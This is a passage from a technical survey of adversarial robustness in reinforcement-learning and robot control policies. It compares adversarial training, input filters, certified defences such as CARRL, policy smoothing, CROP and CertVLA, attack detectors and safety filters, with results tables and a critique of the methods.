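Li and colleagues tested the resulting policy by disturbing its choices in two ways. In one test, the policy sampled some moves from its own probabilities instead of taking the most likely one. In the other, it had to take its least likely move at each of the first few steps. The table shows SPL, which combines success with the directness of the route, on a scale from 0 to 100.

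| Disturbance | Imitation only: SPL | Imitation only: success | With varied routes: SPL | With varied routes: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.97 | 79.40% | 72.65 | 81.88% |
| 40% chance of a random choice at each step | 65.90 | 78.67% | 71.69 | 81.06% |
| 80% chance of a random choice at each step | 61.94 | 77.61% | 69.98 | 79.95% |
| Least likely move at the first three steps | 47.77 | 74.16% | 62.66 | 75.35% |

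With a 40% chance of a random choice, the original policy lost 4.07 SPL points and the retrained one lost 0.96, but their success rates fell by almost the same amount, 0.73 and 0.82 percentage points. After three bad moves, the retrained policy's success rate fell further than the original's, by 6.53 points compared with 5.24, although it still succeeded slightly more often overall. The extra training therefore mainly shortened the detours that followed a mistake and did little to prevent mistakes from causing failure. This fits the reward, which penalizes long routes.

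The two policies may also have faced different amounts of noise, because each one's random choices depended on its own probabilities. A policy that gives its preferred move a probability of 95% will choose a different move 5% of the time, compared with 30% of the time if that probability is 70%. A policy that became more decisive during training would therefore face fewer disturbances. Forcing both policies to make the same wrong moves from the same places would be a fairer test.

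The robot in these tests moved between fixed viewpoints, so the noise represented a wrong choice of direction rather than a slipping wheel. Its camera images were clean, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training helps with blur or fog.

### Training in altered surroundings

Wang and Liu, whose attacker rearranges a simulated kitchen before the task begins, also developed a defense. It looks for the policy π that does best under the worst arrangement of added items, such as onions or dishes:

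max over π, min over ŝ₀, of J(π, ŝ₀), where ŝ₀ differs from the normal start by at most three items

Bad kitchen arrangements can reduce the reward almost to zero, which leaves reinforcement learning with nothing to learn from. Boosted adversarial training therefore has two stages. First, the policy learns by imitation to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the normal one. It then trains by reinforcement learning on a mixture of normal, randomly altered and adversarially chosen kitchens.

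Wang and Liu compared this with three alternatives: the same amount of extra training in the normal kitchen; RADIAL, which trains a policy to resist small changes to its input numbers; and training a policy from scratch on the same mixture of kitchens. The table shows average scores over six kitchen layouts.

| Training | Normal kitchen | Random changes | Changes chosen by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
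| Extra training in the normal kitchen | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied kitchens from the start | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Boosted adversarial training | 418 | 249 | 164 |

RADIAL lost about a third of the normal score and still failed badly when the kitchen changed. This isn't surprising, because it was trained to withstand changes of at most 1/255 per input number, while an added onion can change an input number from 0 to 1. Robustness to tiny errors carried over only weakly to this much larger change.

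Simply training in varied kitchens provided most of the benefit, which suggests that the variety mattered more than the details of the method. Even with the best method, the policy lost about 60% of its normal score under attack. The kitchens are small two-dimensional grids, and the policy receives a complete and accurate description of each one, so the results may not carry over to a robot with a camera in a cluttered room.

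### Defenses that do more damage than the attack

Retraining takes time and can make a policy worse, so some engineers prefer to filter the sensor readings that an existing policy receives. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compared such filters in a Moon-landing game and a simple highway simulator. The policies received lists of numbers, such as positions and speeds, rather than camera images. It tested 192 combinations of trained policy, attack and defense, including cases without an attack or a defense.

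The table shows some of the results under a ten-step gradient attack. DQN selects from a fixed list of actions, while SAC outputs continuous commands. The score is the average reward over several attack budgets, divided by the reward without an attack or a filter, so a score of 1 means no loss of reward.

| Task and algorithm | No filter | Average of last 3 readings | Coarse rounding | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
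|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, DQN | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.43 | −0.47 | −2.02 |
| Landing, SAC | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The attack detector replaces suspicious readings with the last one it accepted. For the SAC policy on the highway, this caused an otherwise harmless attack to produce a loss of 83%. In the landing game, the detector could flag a rapid but genuine change as an attack, and the policy would then act on old information.

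Averaging the last three readings was the most useful filter in the landing game, and Mohan and colleagues describe its performance as consistently strong. But it nearly halved the SAC policy's score on the highway. The average lags one step behind when a position changes steadily, which may matter more for a policy that makes continuous adjustments. A filter that works for one policy can therefore harm another, even on the same task.

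A third highway policy, trained with PPO, scored 1.000 under every attack and with every filter. This may not be useful robustness, because a policy that ignored its observations, like the coin toss, would get the same result.

The attacks in this comparison were probably weaker than a determined attacker's. They altered the readings before the filter processed them, but did not take the filter into account. An attacker who knew about the three-reading average could choose changes that pushed it in the same direction at every step. The ten-step attack also did less damage to the DQN landing policy than the one-step attack, with scores of 0.85 and 0.79 respectively. Each of its steps was a tenth of the budget, so it used the full budget on a reading only if all ten went in the same direction. Both attacks also targeted individual decisions rather than the total reward, so the one that disturbed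 those decisions most did not necessarily cause the worst landing.

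## Certificates, detectors and other defences at run time

The filters that Mohan and colleagues tested changed a policy's readings with no guarantee about the result, and some did more harm than the attack. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that a network's output stays within a bound for every input within the perturbation budget. Other run-time defences check for signs of tampering, or overrule the policy when its command looks dangerous. Most of these defences leave the trained network unchanged, so engineers can add them to a policy that already works.

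### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented the first certificate of this kind for deep reinforcement learning, a method called CARRL. It works with policies such as DQN, which take the action with the highest estimated value Q(s,a). CARRL assumes that the true state s may lie anywhere within ε of the observed state ŝ. For each action it calculates a lower bound, a number that the value cannot fall below anywhere in that range. The robot then takes the action with the highest lower bound:

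chosen action = argmaxₐ Q_L(ŝ,a), where Q_L(ŝ,a) ≤ Q(s,a) for every s within ε of ŝ

Suppose a robot measures the distance x to an obstacle as 1.0 meters, with an error of at most 0.3 meters, so the true distance is between 0.7 and 1.3 meters. The value of driving forward is 2x − 1, and the value of turning is 0.7 + 0.1x.

| Action | Value at the measured distance | Lowest possible value | Highest possible value |
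|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Turn | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

An ordinary policy drives forward, because 1.0 is more than 0.8. CARRL turns, because 0.77 is more than 0.4.

The loss from this caution is 0.2 if the measurement was right, and more if the obstacle is farther away. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a limit on the loss, which is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one. Here the limit is 1.6 − 0.77 = 0.83. The largest loss that can occur is 0.77, at a distance of 1.3 meters. The limit is slightly higher because it compares driving forward at 1.3 meters with turning at 0.7 meters, and the obstacle can't be at both distances.

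A simpler precaution would be to treat every obstacle as 0.3 meters wider than it is, but this was more pessimistic than CARRL's bounds in the examples that Everett and colleagues plotted. CARRL's value estimates also reflect how another pedestrian is likely to react, which a wider outline does not.

### Passing bounds through a network

In a real policy, a neural network replaces the two simple formulas. Finding the network's exact lowest value can take too long for a moving robot, so CARRL uses a faster approximation from research on image classifiers. It starts with the range of each input and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer.

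The difficult part is the ReLU, a common component that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose a unit's input z lies between l and u. If both limits are positive, the output is z, and if both are negative, it is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the calculation can't tell which case applies, so it encloses the output between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

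For z between −1 and 1, the lower and upper lines are 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. At z = −1 the lower line gives −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Widening the range to between −2 and 2 increases the gap between the lines from 0.5 to 1. A larger ε loosens the bounds by widening these gaps and leaving more units undecided.

The bounds get looser with depth. Suppose two units receive the same z, between −1 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true difference is always 0, but the bounds allow one output to be on its lower line while the other is on its upper line, so the calculated range is −0.5 to 0.5. If this difference enters another ReLU, that unit also counts as undecided and adds its own gap, even though its real input is always 0.

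After the last layer, the calculation has a linear function that lies below the network's value everywhere in the range. If each input i can be wrong by up to εᵢ, the lower bound is

Q_L(ŝ,a) = Σ Aᵢŝᵢ + c − Σ εᵢ|Aᵢ|

where the numbers Aᵢ and c come from the network's weights and the ReLU lines. The last term is the worst-case shift of a single-layer network, the same sum that makes faint attacks on images so effective. For driving forward in the example, it gives 2 × 1.0 − 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4. Because each input has its own εᵢ, engineers can allow for errors in a pedestrian's position and none in the robot's own goal.

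For a network with two layers of 64 units, calculating the bounds took about 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 0.3 for an ordinary decision. Everett and colleagues also tried a slower method with tighter bounds. The two methods chose the same action more than 99% of the time when ε was below 0.1, so the looser bounds made little difference for small errors.

### CARRL among pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues tested CARRL on a simulated robot that moved at 1 meter per second and had to get past one other agent, such as a pedestrian. The robot chose among 11 changes of heading, up to 30 degrees to either side. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. Noise and attacks affected only the other agent's measured position. They ran 500 trips in each setting.

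Both random noise and attacks made the ordinary policy collide more often and get less reward. With either one, raising ε reduced collisions, and it also increased the reward until ε reached about 0.1 meters. When the measurements were correct, a small ε barely lowered the reward.

In one run, the measured position was off by up to 0.4 meters in each direction. The ordinary policy hit the other agent, while CARRL with an ε of 0.1 passed safely. That ε was too small for the proof to apply, since random errors of this kind stay within 0.1 meters in both directions only about 6% of the time. The run therefore doesn't demonstrate the guarantee, but it suggests that some caution helps even when ε is too small.

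The reward dropped sharply when the range exceeded 0.1 meters, because the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Lütjens and colleagues attribute this to unreliable value estimates, since a large range includes situations far from anything in the training data. They add that even perfect estimates might not help, because the robot may stop or flee if every available move could end in a collision.

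The best ε increased with the size of the attack, but the first study found no such link for random noise. An attack pushes the measurement to the edge of the allowed range, while most random errors fall well inside it. Protecting against the full range of random noise therefore makes the robot more cautious than it usually needs to be.

Engineers also have to know the right ε. Everett and colleagues suggest setting it to twice the standard deviation on the sensor's data sheet, which covers about 95% of errors if they follow a normal distribution. At ten independent readings per second, one error would still exceed ε every two seconds on average.

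### Certifying an action or a whole trip

CARRL's proof covers the network's estimates at each step. If the network wrongly gives a high value to driving into a glass door, the robot still crashes even though the certificate is valid. Kumar, Levine and Feizi made this objection in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and proposed a guarantee on the actual reward of a whole trip.

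In policy smoothing, the robot adds random noise to each of its own observations before the policy uses them, both in training and afterward. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small attack shifts this noise only slightly, so it can change the probability of success only by a limited amount. If the robot succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under attack

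P(success) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. B is the attacker's budget for the entire trip, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If p is 95%, the guaranteed success rate is 74% when B equals σ and 36% when B is twice σ.

The attacker can watch what happens and save its budget for the most important moments. The guarantee is a lower bound on total reward, so individual actions may still change under attack. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes of each of four tasks to calculate the guarantees with 95% confidence. In a pole-balancing task and a one-round version of Pong, the guaranteed average was higher than undefended policies' scores under an actual attack.

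In full games of Pong, the guarantees did not scale with the length of the game. Even faint changes can also use up a budget that covers the whole trip. If an attacker changes every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by one brightness level out of 255 for 100 frames, this uses a budget of about 3.3, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. To keep B/σ at 1, the robot would have to add noise with a standard deviation 3.3 times the full brightness range, which would obscure the image. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly against changes that are extremely faint or limited to a few frames or pixels. A follow-up, *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), calculates the lower bound on the average reward directly by optimization.

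Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, offered certificates for single actions as well as for total reward. To certify an action, their method averages the network's value estimates over many noisy copies of the observation. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, let q₁ be the average for the best action and q₂ the average for the second best. No change to the observation with a Euclidean length below

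r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can alter the choice. If σ is 0.1 and the two averages are 0.8 and 0.6, r is about 0.03. Adding more noise raises the first factor but brings the two averages closer together, so the best σ depends on the task.

One version of CROP bounds the total reward using the range of scores that the policy gets with random noise. If an attacker can change each of 100 observations by 0.01 and σ is 0.1, the median score under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the scores without an attack. Another version works out which actions the attacker could force at each step, follows every resulting route and reports the worst total. This total is a firm minimum only where the same action always has the same result. The number of routes can also grow very quickly, reaching about a million with two possible actions at each of 20 steps.

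| Method | What it guarantees | What the budget limits |
|---|---|---|
| CARRL | The action's estimated value is close enough to the best | The error in each input |
| Policy smoothing | A minimum average reward | All changes during the trip, combined |
| CROP, for actions | The action stays the same | The change to one observation |
| CROP, for rewards | A minimum average, percentile or total reward | The change to each observation |

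Wu and colleagues applied CROP to policies from nine training methods. RADIAL had the strongest certificates in the game Freeway, while Zhang and colleagues' penalty on sudden changes of action did best in Pong. Some policies that scored equally well under a real attack had very different certificates. Either the attack missed a weakness in the policies with weaker certificates, or the proof was looser for them.

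### Certificates for cameras and large models

Wu and colleagues consider CARRL suitable only for tasks with few inputs, and *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few verification studies handle camera images directly. Proving a property of a whole trip also requires predicting what the camera will see from each new position. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) does this by replacing the camera with a network that generates one image for each state.

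A single image per state leaves out changes in lighting and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore gives the image generator extra inputs that represent physical quantities, each with its own range. A proof that covers those ranges covers every image the generator can produce within them. The calculation happens before the system is in use, so it doesn't slow the vehicle down.

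One verification program, applied to an emergency-braking system, divides the possible starting states into small cells and simulates many runs from each to look for a failure. If it finds none, it tries to prove the cell safe by passing bounds through the image generator, the controller and the vehicle's motion, splitting the problem into smaller parts when the bounds are too loose. It can also work backward from the crash states to show that the vehicle never reaches them.

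With grayscale images, the program decided every cell of the state space, either proving it safe or finding a failure. The best earlier method had left 38% of the state space undecided. With color images, which nobody had verified before, the program decided more than 80%. The proof applies to a real vehicle only if the image generator imitates the real camera well, and this generator learned from simulated images.

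Large models need a different approach, because passing bounds through billions of parameters gives very loose results. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, protect vision-language-action models by covering parts of the image. Their attacker can paint anything at all inside one region of limited size. The defense works in four steps:

1. It prepares a set of masks, arranged so that at least one completely hides any region of the assumed size.
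2. It hides part of the image with one mask and records the model's command.
3. It adds each of the masks in turn as a second mask and checks whether the command stays roughly the same.
4. If the command passes every check, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the process starts again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must hide the attacker's patch, so a command that passes every check is close to one the patch could not have influenced, whatever was printed on it. If no command passes, the robot carries out the best candidate without a certificate.

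The table shows results for four models on simulated robot-arm tasks. A trip counts as certified only if it succeeded and every decision passed the checks.

| Model | Patch: succeeded | Patch: certified | Altered object texture: succeeded | Altered object texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
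| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

On a real robot arm running π0.5, a printed patch cut successes from 9 to 4 in 10 trials. The defense raised successes to 6, of which 3 were certified. Ten trials are too few to show that the improvement was more than chance.

The checks take a lot of computing. Lu and colleagues tested one setting with 64 masks, where the model has to run at least 65 times to certify a command. The program saves work by rejecting a first mask as soon as one check fails, but a single decision can still take more than 4,000 runs in the worst case. A patch also looks larger as a vehicle approaches it. One that is 20 pixels wide at 4 meters is 40 pixels wide at 2 meters, which would exceed the 38-pixel limit in one of their settings.

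Masking can also hide objects the car needs to see. Suppose a stop sign is the car's only reason to brake, and the sign fits behind one mask. Once that mask hides the sign, the car drives on no matter which second mask the defense adds, so the command to drive on passes every check. The certificate would be valid, but the car would run the stop sign. Lu and colleagues' guarantee of success at the task holds only if commands consistent with the masked images are good enough to complete it. Road signs and traffic lights can break that condition.

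### Fog, signs and other errors outside the budget

A certificate applies only to the errors it assumes. Suppose it covers changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel, and fog with a brightness of 200 halves the contrast of the scene. A dark pixel at level 40 then rises to 120, a change ten times as large as the certificate covers. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't guarantee how the robot will behave in this fog.

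Raising the budget to 80 levels would not solve this. The range would then include this fog, but it would also include images in which a faint obstacle appears or disappears, so no single action would be good for all of them. The robot would behave like the one that ran away from pedestrians.

A better-chosen set of errors can help. In Pong, Everett and colleagues assumed an attacker who moves the image of the ball down by a few pixels. This changes some pixels a lot but allows only a handful of ball positions, so CARRL could check them all. Its score recovered most when the assumed shift was about as large as the real one. Akinwande and colleagues' ranges of physical conditions follow the same idea. If fog density were one of those conditions, a proof could cover fog up to a stated density, provided the generated fog looked like real fog.

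Designers still have to specify in advance which conditions a certificate covers. A patch certificate covers a printed command of any wording if the sign is small enough, but it doesn't cover a larger sign or a second one elsewhere in the view, and a pixel budget covers neither. Everett and colleagues left disturbances to the robot's movement, such as an unexpected force, to future work.

A defense can still help in conditions its proof does not cover. In the pedestrian simulation, a larger ε also reduced collisions with agents that deliberately steered into the robot, because the robot kept more distance from them. Only tests can show such benefits. None of these certificates includes a way to detect when conditions have left the assumed range.

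### Detecting an altered image

A detector tries to warn of an attack. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, detect attacks by measuring how the network's loss curves around an image. An attack searches near an image for a point where the network strongly prefers a wrong action, and the loss curves differently around such a point than around an ordinary image. The detector takes a small step from the current image, compares the actual loss with a straight-line prediction, and raises an alarm if the difference is far from its usual value. This takes one gradient calculation and two runs of the network.

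The table shows the share of altered images the detector caught in seven Atari games, with the threshold set so that 1% of clean images caused false alarms. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a slower method that searches for a very small change. In the last column, the attacker knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

| Game | One-step gradient attack | Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner, evading the detector |
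|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 99.7% | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| Road Runner | 100% | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 100% | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 99.5% | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 99.4% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 100% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 99.9% | 71.3% | 65.7% |

In a separate test, an older detector caught fewer than 2% of the images altered by an evasive attacker. Even a 38% detection rate can be useful against an attack that lasts for several frames. If each altered frame were detected independently at that rate, the detector would catch at least one of three 76% of the time. But an attacker might evade detection more often than the table suggests, because Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only evasive attacks that kept at least 90% of their effect on the policy, and they found that weaker attacks were harder to detect.

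The theory behind this detector gives no reason to expect it to detect fog or a dirty lens, because neither is optimized to fool the network. Those need a different kind of detector, like the one Tesla built to recognize poor visibility.

### Comparing sensors

Comparing two sensors that measure the same thing can reveal errors caused by either an attack or natural noise. Suppose a camera puts an obstacle at 10 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters, and a lidar puts it at 7 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both work normally and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.1²), or about 0.51 meters. A difference of 3 meters is almost six times that, so something is probably wrong.

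Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is at fault, but adding a third can if its errors have different causes from theirs. The AD² detector applies a similar check to overlapping camera views. This check adds less protection in fog because all the cameras lose contrast together.

Agreement between sensors can also be misleading. A camera and a lidar may both miss a clean glass door and so both indicate that the way is clear. Comparing sensors also cannot expose a command printed on a sign, because the sign is really there.

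### Overruling the policy

A safety filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it could lead to a crash. The simplest version for a wheeled robot keeps enough room to stop:

minimum distance = v·t + v²/(2b) + ε

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, b is the braking deceleration and ε is the largest error in the measured distance. At 2 meters per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, braking at 2 meters per second squared and an error of up to 0.3 meters, the robot needs 0.4 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.7 meters. The filter lets the policy's commands through while the measured distance ahead is greater than this, and brakes when it isn't.

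The filter's protection against stationary obstacles works even if an attacker controls every command the policy gives, because it does not depend on the neural network. It does depend on the floor and the distance sensor. On wet tiles that halve the braking force, the robot needs 2.4 meters to stop even with a perfect sensor, so a filter set for dry tiles would brake too late. The filter also will not brake for a glass door that the sensor misses.

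Filters also need a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for a small indoor robot, but a car that stops in a highway lane creates a new danger, and a drone has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land. A filter can also be too cautious, like the safety controller that made Interfuser stop unnecessarily in CARLA.

Slowing down is often a better response to an uncertain alarm than stopping. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate that checks ten images per second would stop the robot needlessly about every ten seconds. If the robot instead slows from 2 meters per second to 1, its stopping distance falls from 1.7 meters to 0.75. It can keep moving while it collects more readings, and stop only if the alarm continues or the space ahead runs out.

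## What adversarial training costs a robot in practice

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on ordinary inputs, which is known as the trade-off between robustness and nominal performance. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary training easily exceeds 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, while a prizewinning robust method reached 89%. A robot acts on its network's outputs, so the same loss of accuracy can ruin a trip. When they tested adversarially trained networks on a physical robot, none controlled it better than the ordinary networks, and most did worse.

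### A robot that follows a person

The robot had four wheels, a camera and a laser scanner. A person switched it on and off with gestures, and while it was on, it had to face that person from about a meter away. One network sorted camera images into three classes: enable, disable and idle. A second network turned 541 laser distances into one of seven commands, such as "stay" or "left forward". The gesture network was trained on 1,825 labeled images and the driving network on 2,705 labeled scans.

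The researchers hardened the gesture network with one-step adversarial training, using perturbation budgets of 1 and 2 brightness levels out of 255. For the laser network, they wanted a guarantee that the robot would never drive forward into an object right in front of it. An ordinary budget can't express this, because it covers only small changes to the recorded scans. They therefore introduced safety-domain training, which minimizes

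(1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) Σ max over x in Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss of the network f over n training examples. In the second, each of the k safety domains Dⱼ is a region of possible sensor readings, zⱼ is the correct output throughout that region, and λ weights the worst-case loss. Adversarial training is the special case with no first term, in which each domain consists of all images within the budget of one training image. For the laser network, bound propagation gave an upper limit on the worst loss in each domain, so the result was a certificate.

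### Where the theory expects errors

Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, using a threshold η (eta) for an unacceptable loss:

- A transient error occurs at a single input, while the loss stays below η at every other input nearby. The robot might misread one frame of a video.
- A systematic error affects every input, as when a robot always steers too far left.
- A conditional error affects one part of the data. The average loss is above η there and below η everywhere else, as when a robot drives badly only near walls.

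Their main theorem is that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors:

E[L | x inside a domain] ≤ E[L | x outside all domains]

It assumes that the network does no better on new data than on its training data, that the domains are bounded, and that no training example contradicts the domain it lies in. It also assumes that training continues until the loss is at most δ everywhere in the domains, and that δ is no higher than the total training loss. The last condition excludes tasks so easy that the network fits them almost perfectly.

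The proof assumes that the training loss is at least δ. The average loss on all new data is at least as high as the training loss, so it is also at least δ. Since the loss inside the domains is at most δ, the average loss outside them must be at least δ.

This argument has a gap. The proof needs the ordinary loss alone to be at least δ, but the assumption only requires this of the total training loss, which includes the safety term. Suppose δ is 0.10, λ is 1, the ordinary loss is 0.05 and the safety term is 0.08. The total is 0.13, so the assumption holds, but the network could still do better outside the domains than inside. Assuming that the ordinary loss is at least δ would close the gap.

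Even then, the theorem compares two regions of the same network, so it doesn't show that hardening made either region worse than ordinary training would have. A further result addresses this by also assuming locality and training stability. Locality means that a network's performance at one point doesn't depend on points more than a distance K away. Training stability means that retraining doesn't by itself change the expected loss.

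Any errors that a hardened network makes but an ordinary one doesn't must lie within K of a safety domain. At a point farther than K from every domain, locality means the domains have no effect, so by stability the two networks should do equally well. The paper prints this inequality backwards, placing the errors at least K away, but its locality assumption and its description of errors near the boundaries both require the opposite.

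For the laser network, the theory predicts errors when the robot drives forward near obstacles. In adversarial training on images, the domains are tiny and surround every training image, so errors could appear anywhere. Both predictions are strong simplifications, because the network uses the same parameters for all inputs, so a change made for one region can easily affect another.

### Seven scenarios on the physical robot

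The researchers tested each network in seven scenarios. The laser networks had to follow a person around boxes, through a gate and down a narrow hallway, among other tasks. The certified networks had three levels of strictness. "Blocked" in the table means the network must never choose a forward command.

| Training | When forward is blocked | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
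| Ordinary | Never | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | Three neighboring readings under 20 cm, the others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | One reading under 20 cm, the others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | One reading under 20 cm, the others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network passed every test, but an attacker could make it drive forward when a large object was 10 centimeters ahead. The certified networks were immune to this attack but performed worse at the task.

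With only seven scenarios, the difference between the ordinary and level 1 networks could be due to chance. If two failures were distributed at random among their 14 runs, both would fall on the level 1 network about 23% of the time. The overall pattern is harder to attribute to chance. The networks trained at stricter levels also failed every scenario that the level 1 network failed, and all the failures at levels 1 and 2 happened during forward driving, close to the edge of the domains, as the theory predicts.

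A safety filter could have given the same guarantee without retraining. All three levels depend directly on the laser readings, so a rule that blocks forward commands when any reading is under 20 centimeters would cover them all and leave the network's other decisions unchanged. The trials are therefore strong evidence against training a network to follow this rule, but weaker evidence against enforcing it with a filter.

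For the gesture network, the researchers counted how often a misread gesture wrongly switched the robot on or off.

| Training budget | Accuracy on training images under attack | Accuracy on clean validation images | Wrong switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 99.7%, without an attack | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

Image changes within the budget of 2 are too small for a person to see, yet training against them produced nine times as many wrong switches. These occurred in all seven scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues interpret them as transient errors. The spread across scenarios is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't prove it, because they did not test whether each error was isolated among similar images.

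The training at this budget also failed to protect the network, perhaps because the researchers retrained only its last few layers. About 45% of the images in the collection show the idle class, so a network that always answered "idle" would be right about 45% of the time under any attack. The hardened network was right only 32.5% of the time.

### Larger networks and better training

In a 2023 journal follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer methods would change the conclusion. They trained 456 models for driving, reading gestures and following a person by laser. The methods included larger networks, smoother activation functions in place of the ReLU, and stronger weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. They also tried vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches,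 and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights during training.

There was a theoretical reason to try larger networks. A network needs roughly n parameters to fit n examples with d input numbers each, but about n × d to fit them smoothly. By this rule, smoothly fitting about 1,830 color images of 256 by 256 pixels would require some 360 million parameters. The ResNet50 used as the gesture network in the 2021 trials has 24 million.

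For the driving task, networks learned to predict the curve of the road ahead from recordings of a human driver in summer and winter. The closed-loop tests used new summer and winter data, plus autumn and night data, which the networks had never seen. Most ordinary networks drove all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. With large training budgets, no adversarially trained network drove safely, although the enlarged network and the vision transformer did better than the original small one. Stronger weight decay helped only at small budgets, and the smoother components made driving worse.

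Adversarial training also worsened driving in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. As in Korkmaz's brightness tests, training against small computed changes made a natural change harder to handle. The car drove best across all four conditions after ordinary training. Nobody attacked the car in these runs, so they don't measure how much adversarial training helps against attacks.

The gesture results are more favorable. The researchers measured accuracy under a multi-step attack with a budget of 8 on validation images from the original collection, and ordinary accuracy on 459 newly collected images. The table gives averages over five training runs.

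| Network and parameters | Training budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, 22 million | 0 | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ResNet50, 24 million | 0 | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50, 24 million | 4 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| ResNet101, 43 million | 8 | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million | 0 | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million | 2 | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million | 8 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
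| ViT-Large, 304 million | 8, with weight perturbation | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Adversarial training sometimes collapsed. The ResNet101 with a budget of 8 got 41.7% of the new images right in every run, almost exactly the share that show the idle class. The largest vision transformer, trained with weight perturbation, got 89.7% right under attack and 88.9% right on new images. Its error rate on new images was 11.1%, nearly twice the 5.9% of the best ordinarily trained network. It scored three points higher than the same network after ordinary training, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

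Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of nominal accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Their best gesture result is an exception, with accuracy rising almost 89 points under attack and nominal accuracy falling about 5. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If every mistake is equally harmful, the hardened network does less harm overall only when more than about 1 image in 18 is under attack. If a mistake under attack is 100 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,700. These estimates combine results from two sets of images, and a stronger attack could change them.

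Making the certified laser networks larger helped little. Increasing the parameters from 360,000 to 5.7 million raised the best accuracy to 78.7% at level 1 and 78.5% at level 2, while level 3 stayed near 54%. Lechner and colleagues estimated from the earlier trials that the robot needs at least 80% accuracy. That threshold is rough, since the trials show only that a network with 84.7% accuracy passed every scenario and one with 76.8% failed two.

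### Driving systems and pretrained robot models

Both studies trained networks on small datasets, by imitation or from labels, so their results might not hold for larger systems with more data. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested UniAD and VAD, the same two research systems that Geng and colleagues exposed to hostile drivers. Its method also adds perturbations between the modules inside each network and adjusts the weight of each module's loss. The table gives the average distance in meters between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds, in an open-loop test.

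| System and training | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, ordinary | 1.08 | 2.55 |
| UniAD, four standard kinds of adversarial training | 1.38–1.46 | 2.15–2.68 |
| UniAD, module-wise | 1.28 | 1.78 |
| VAD, ordinary | 0.73 | 1.35 |
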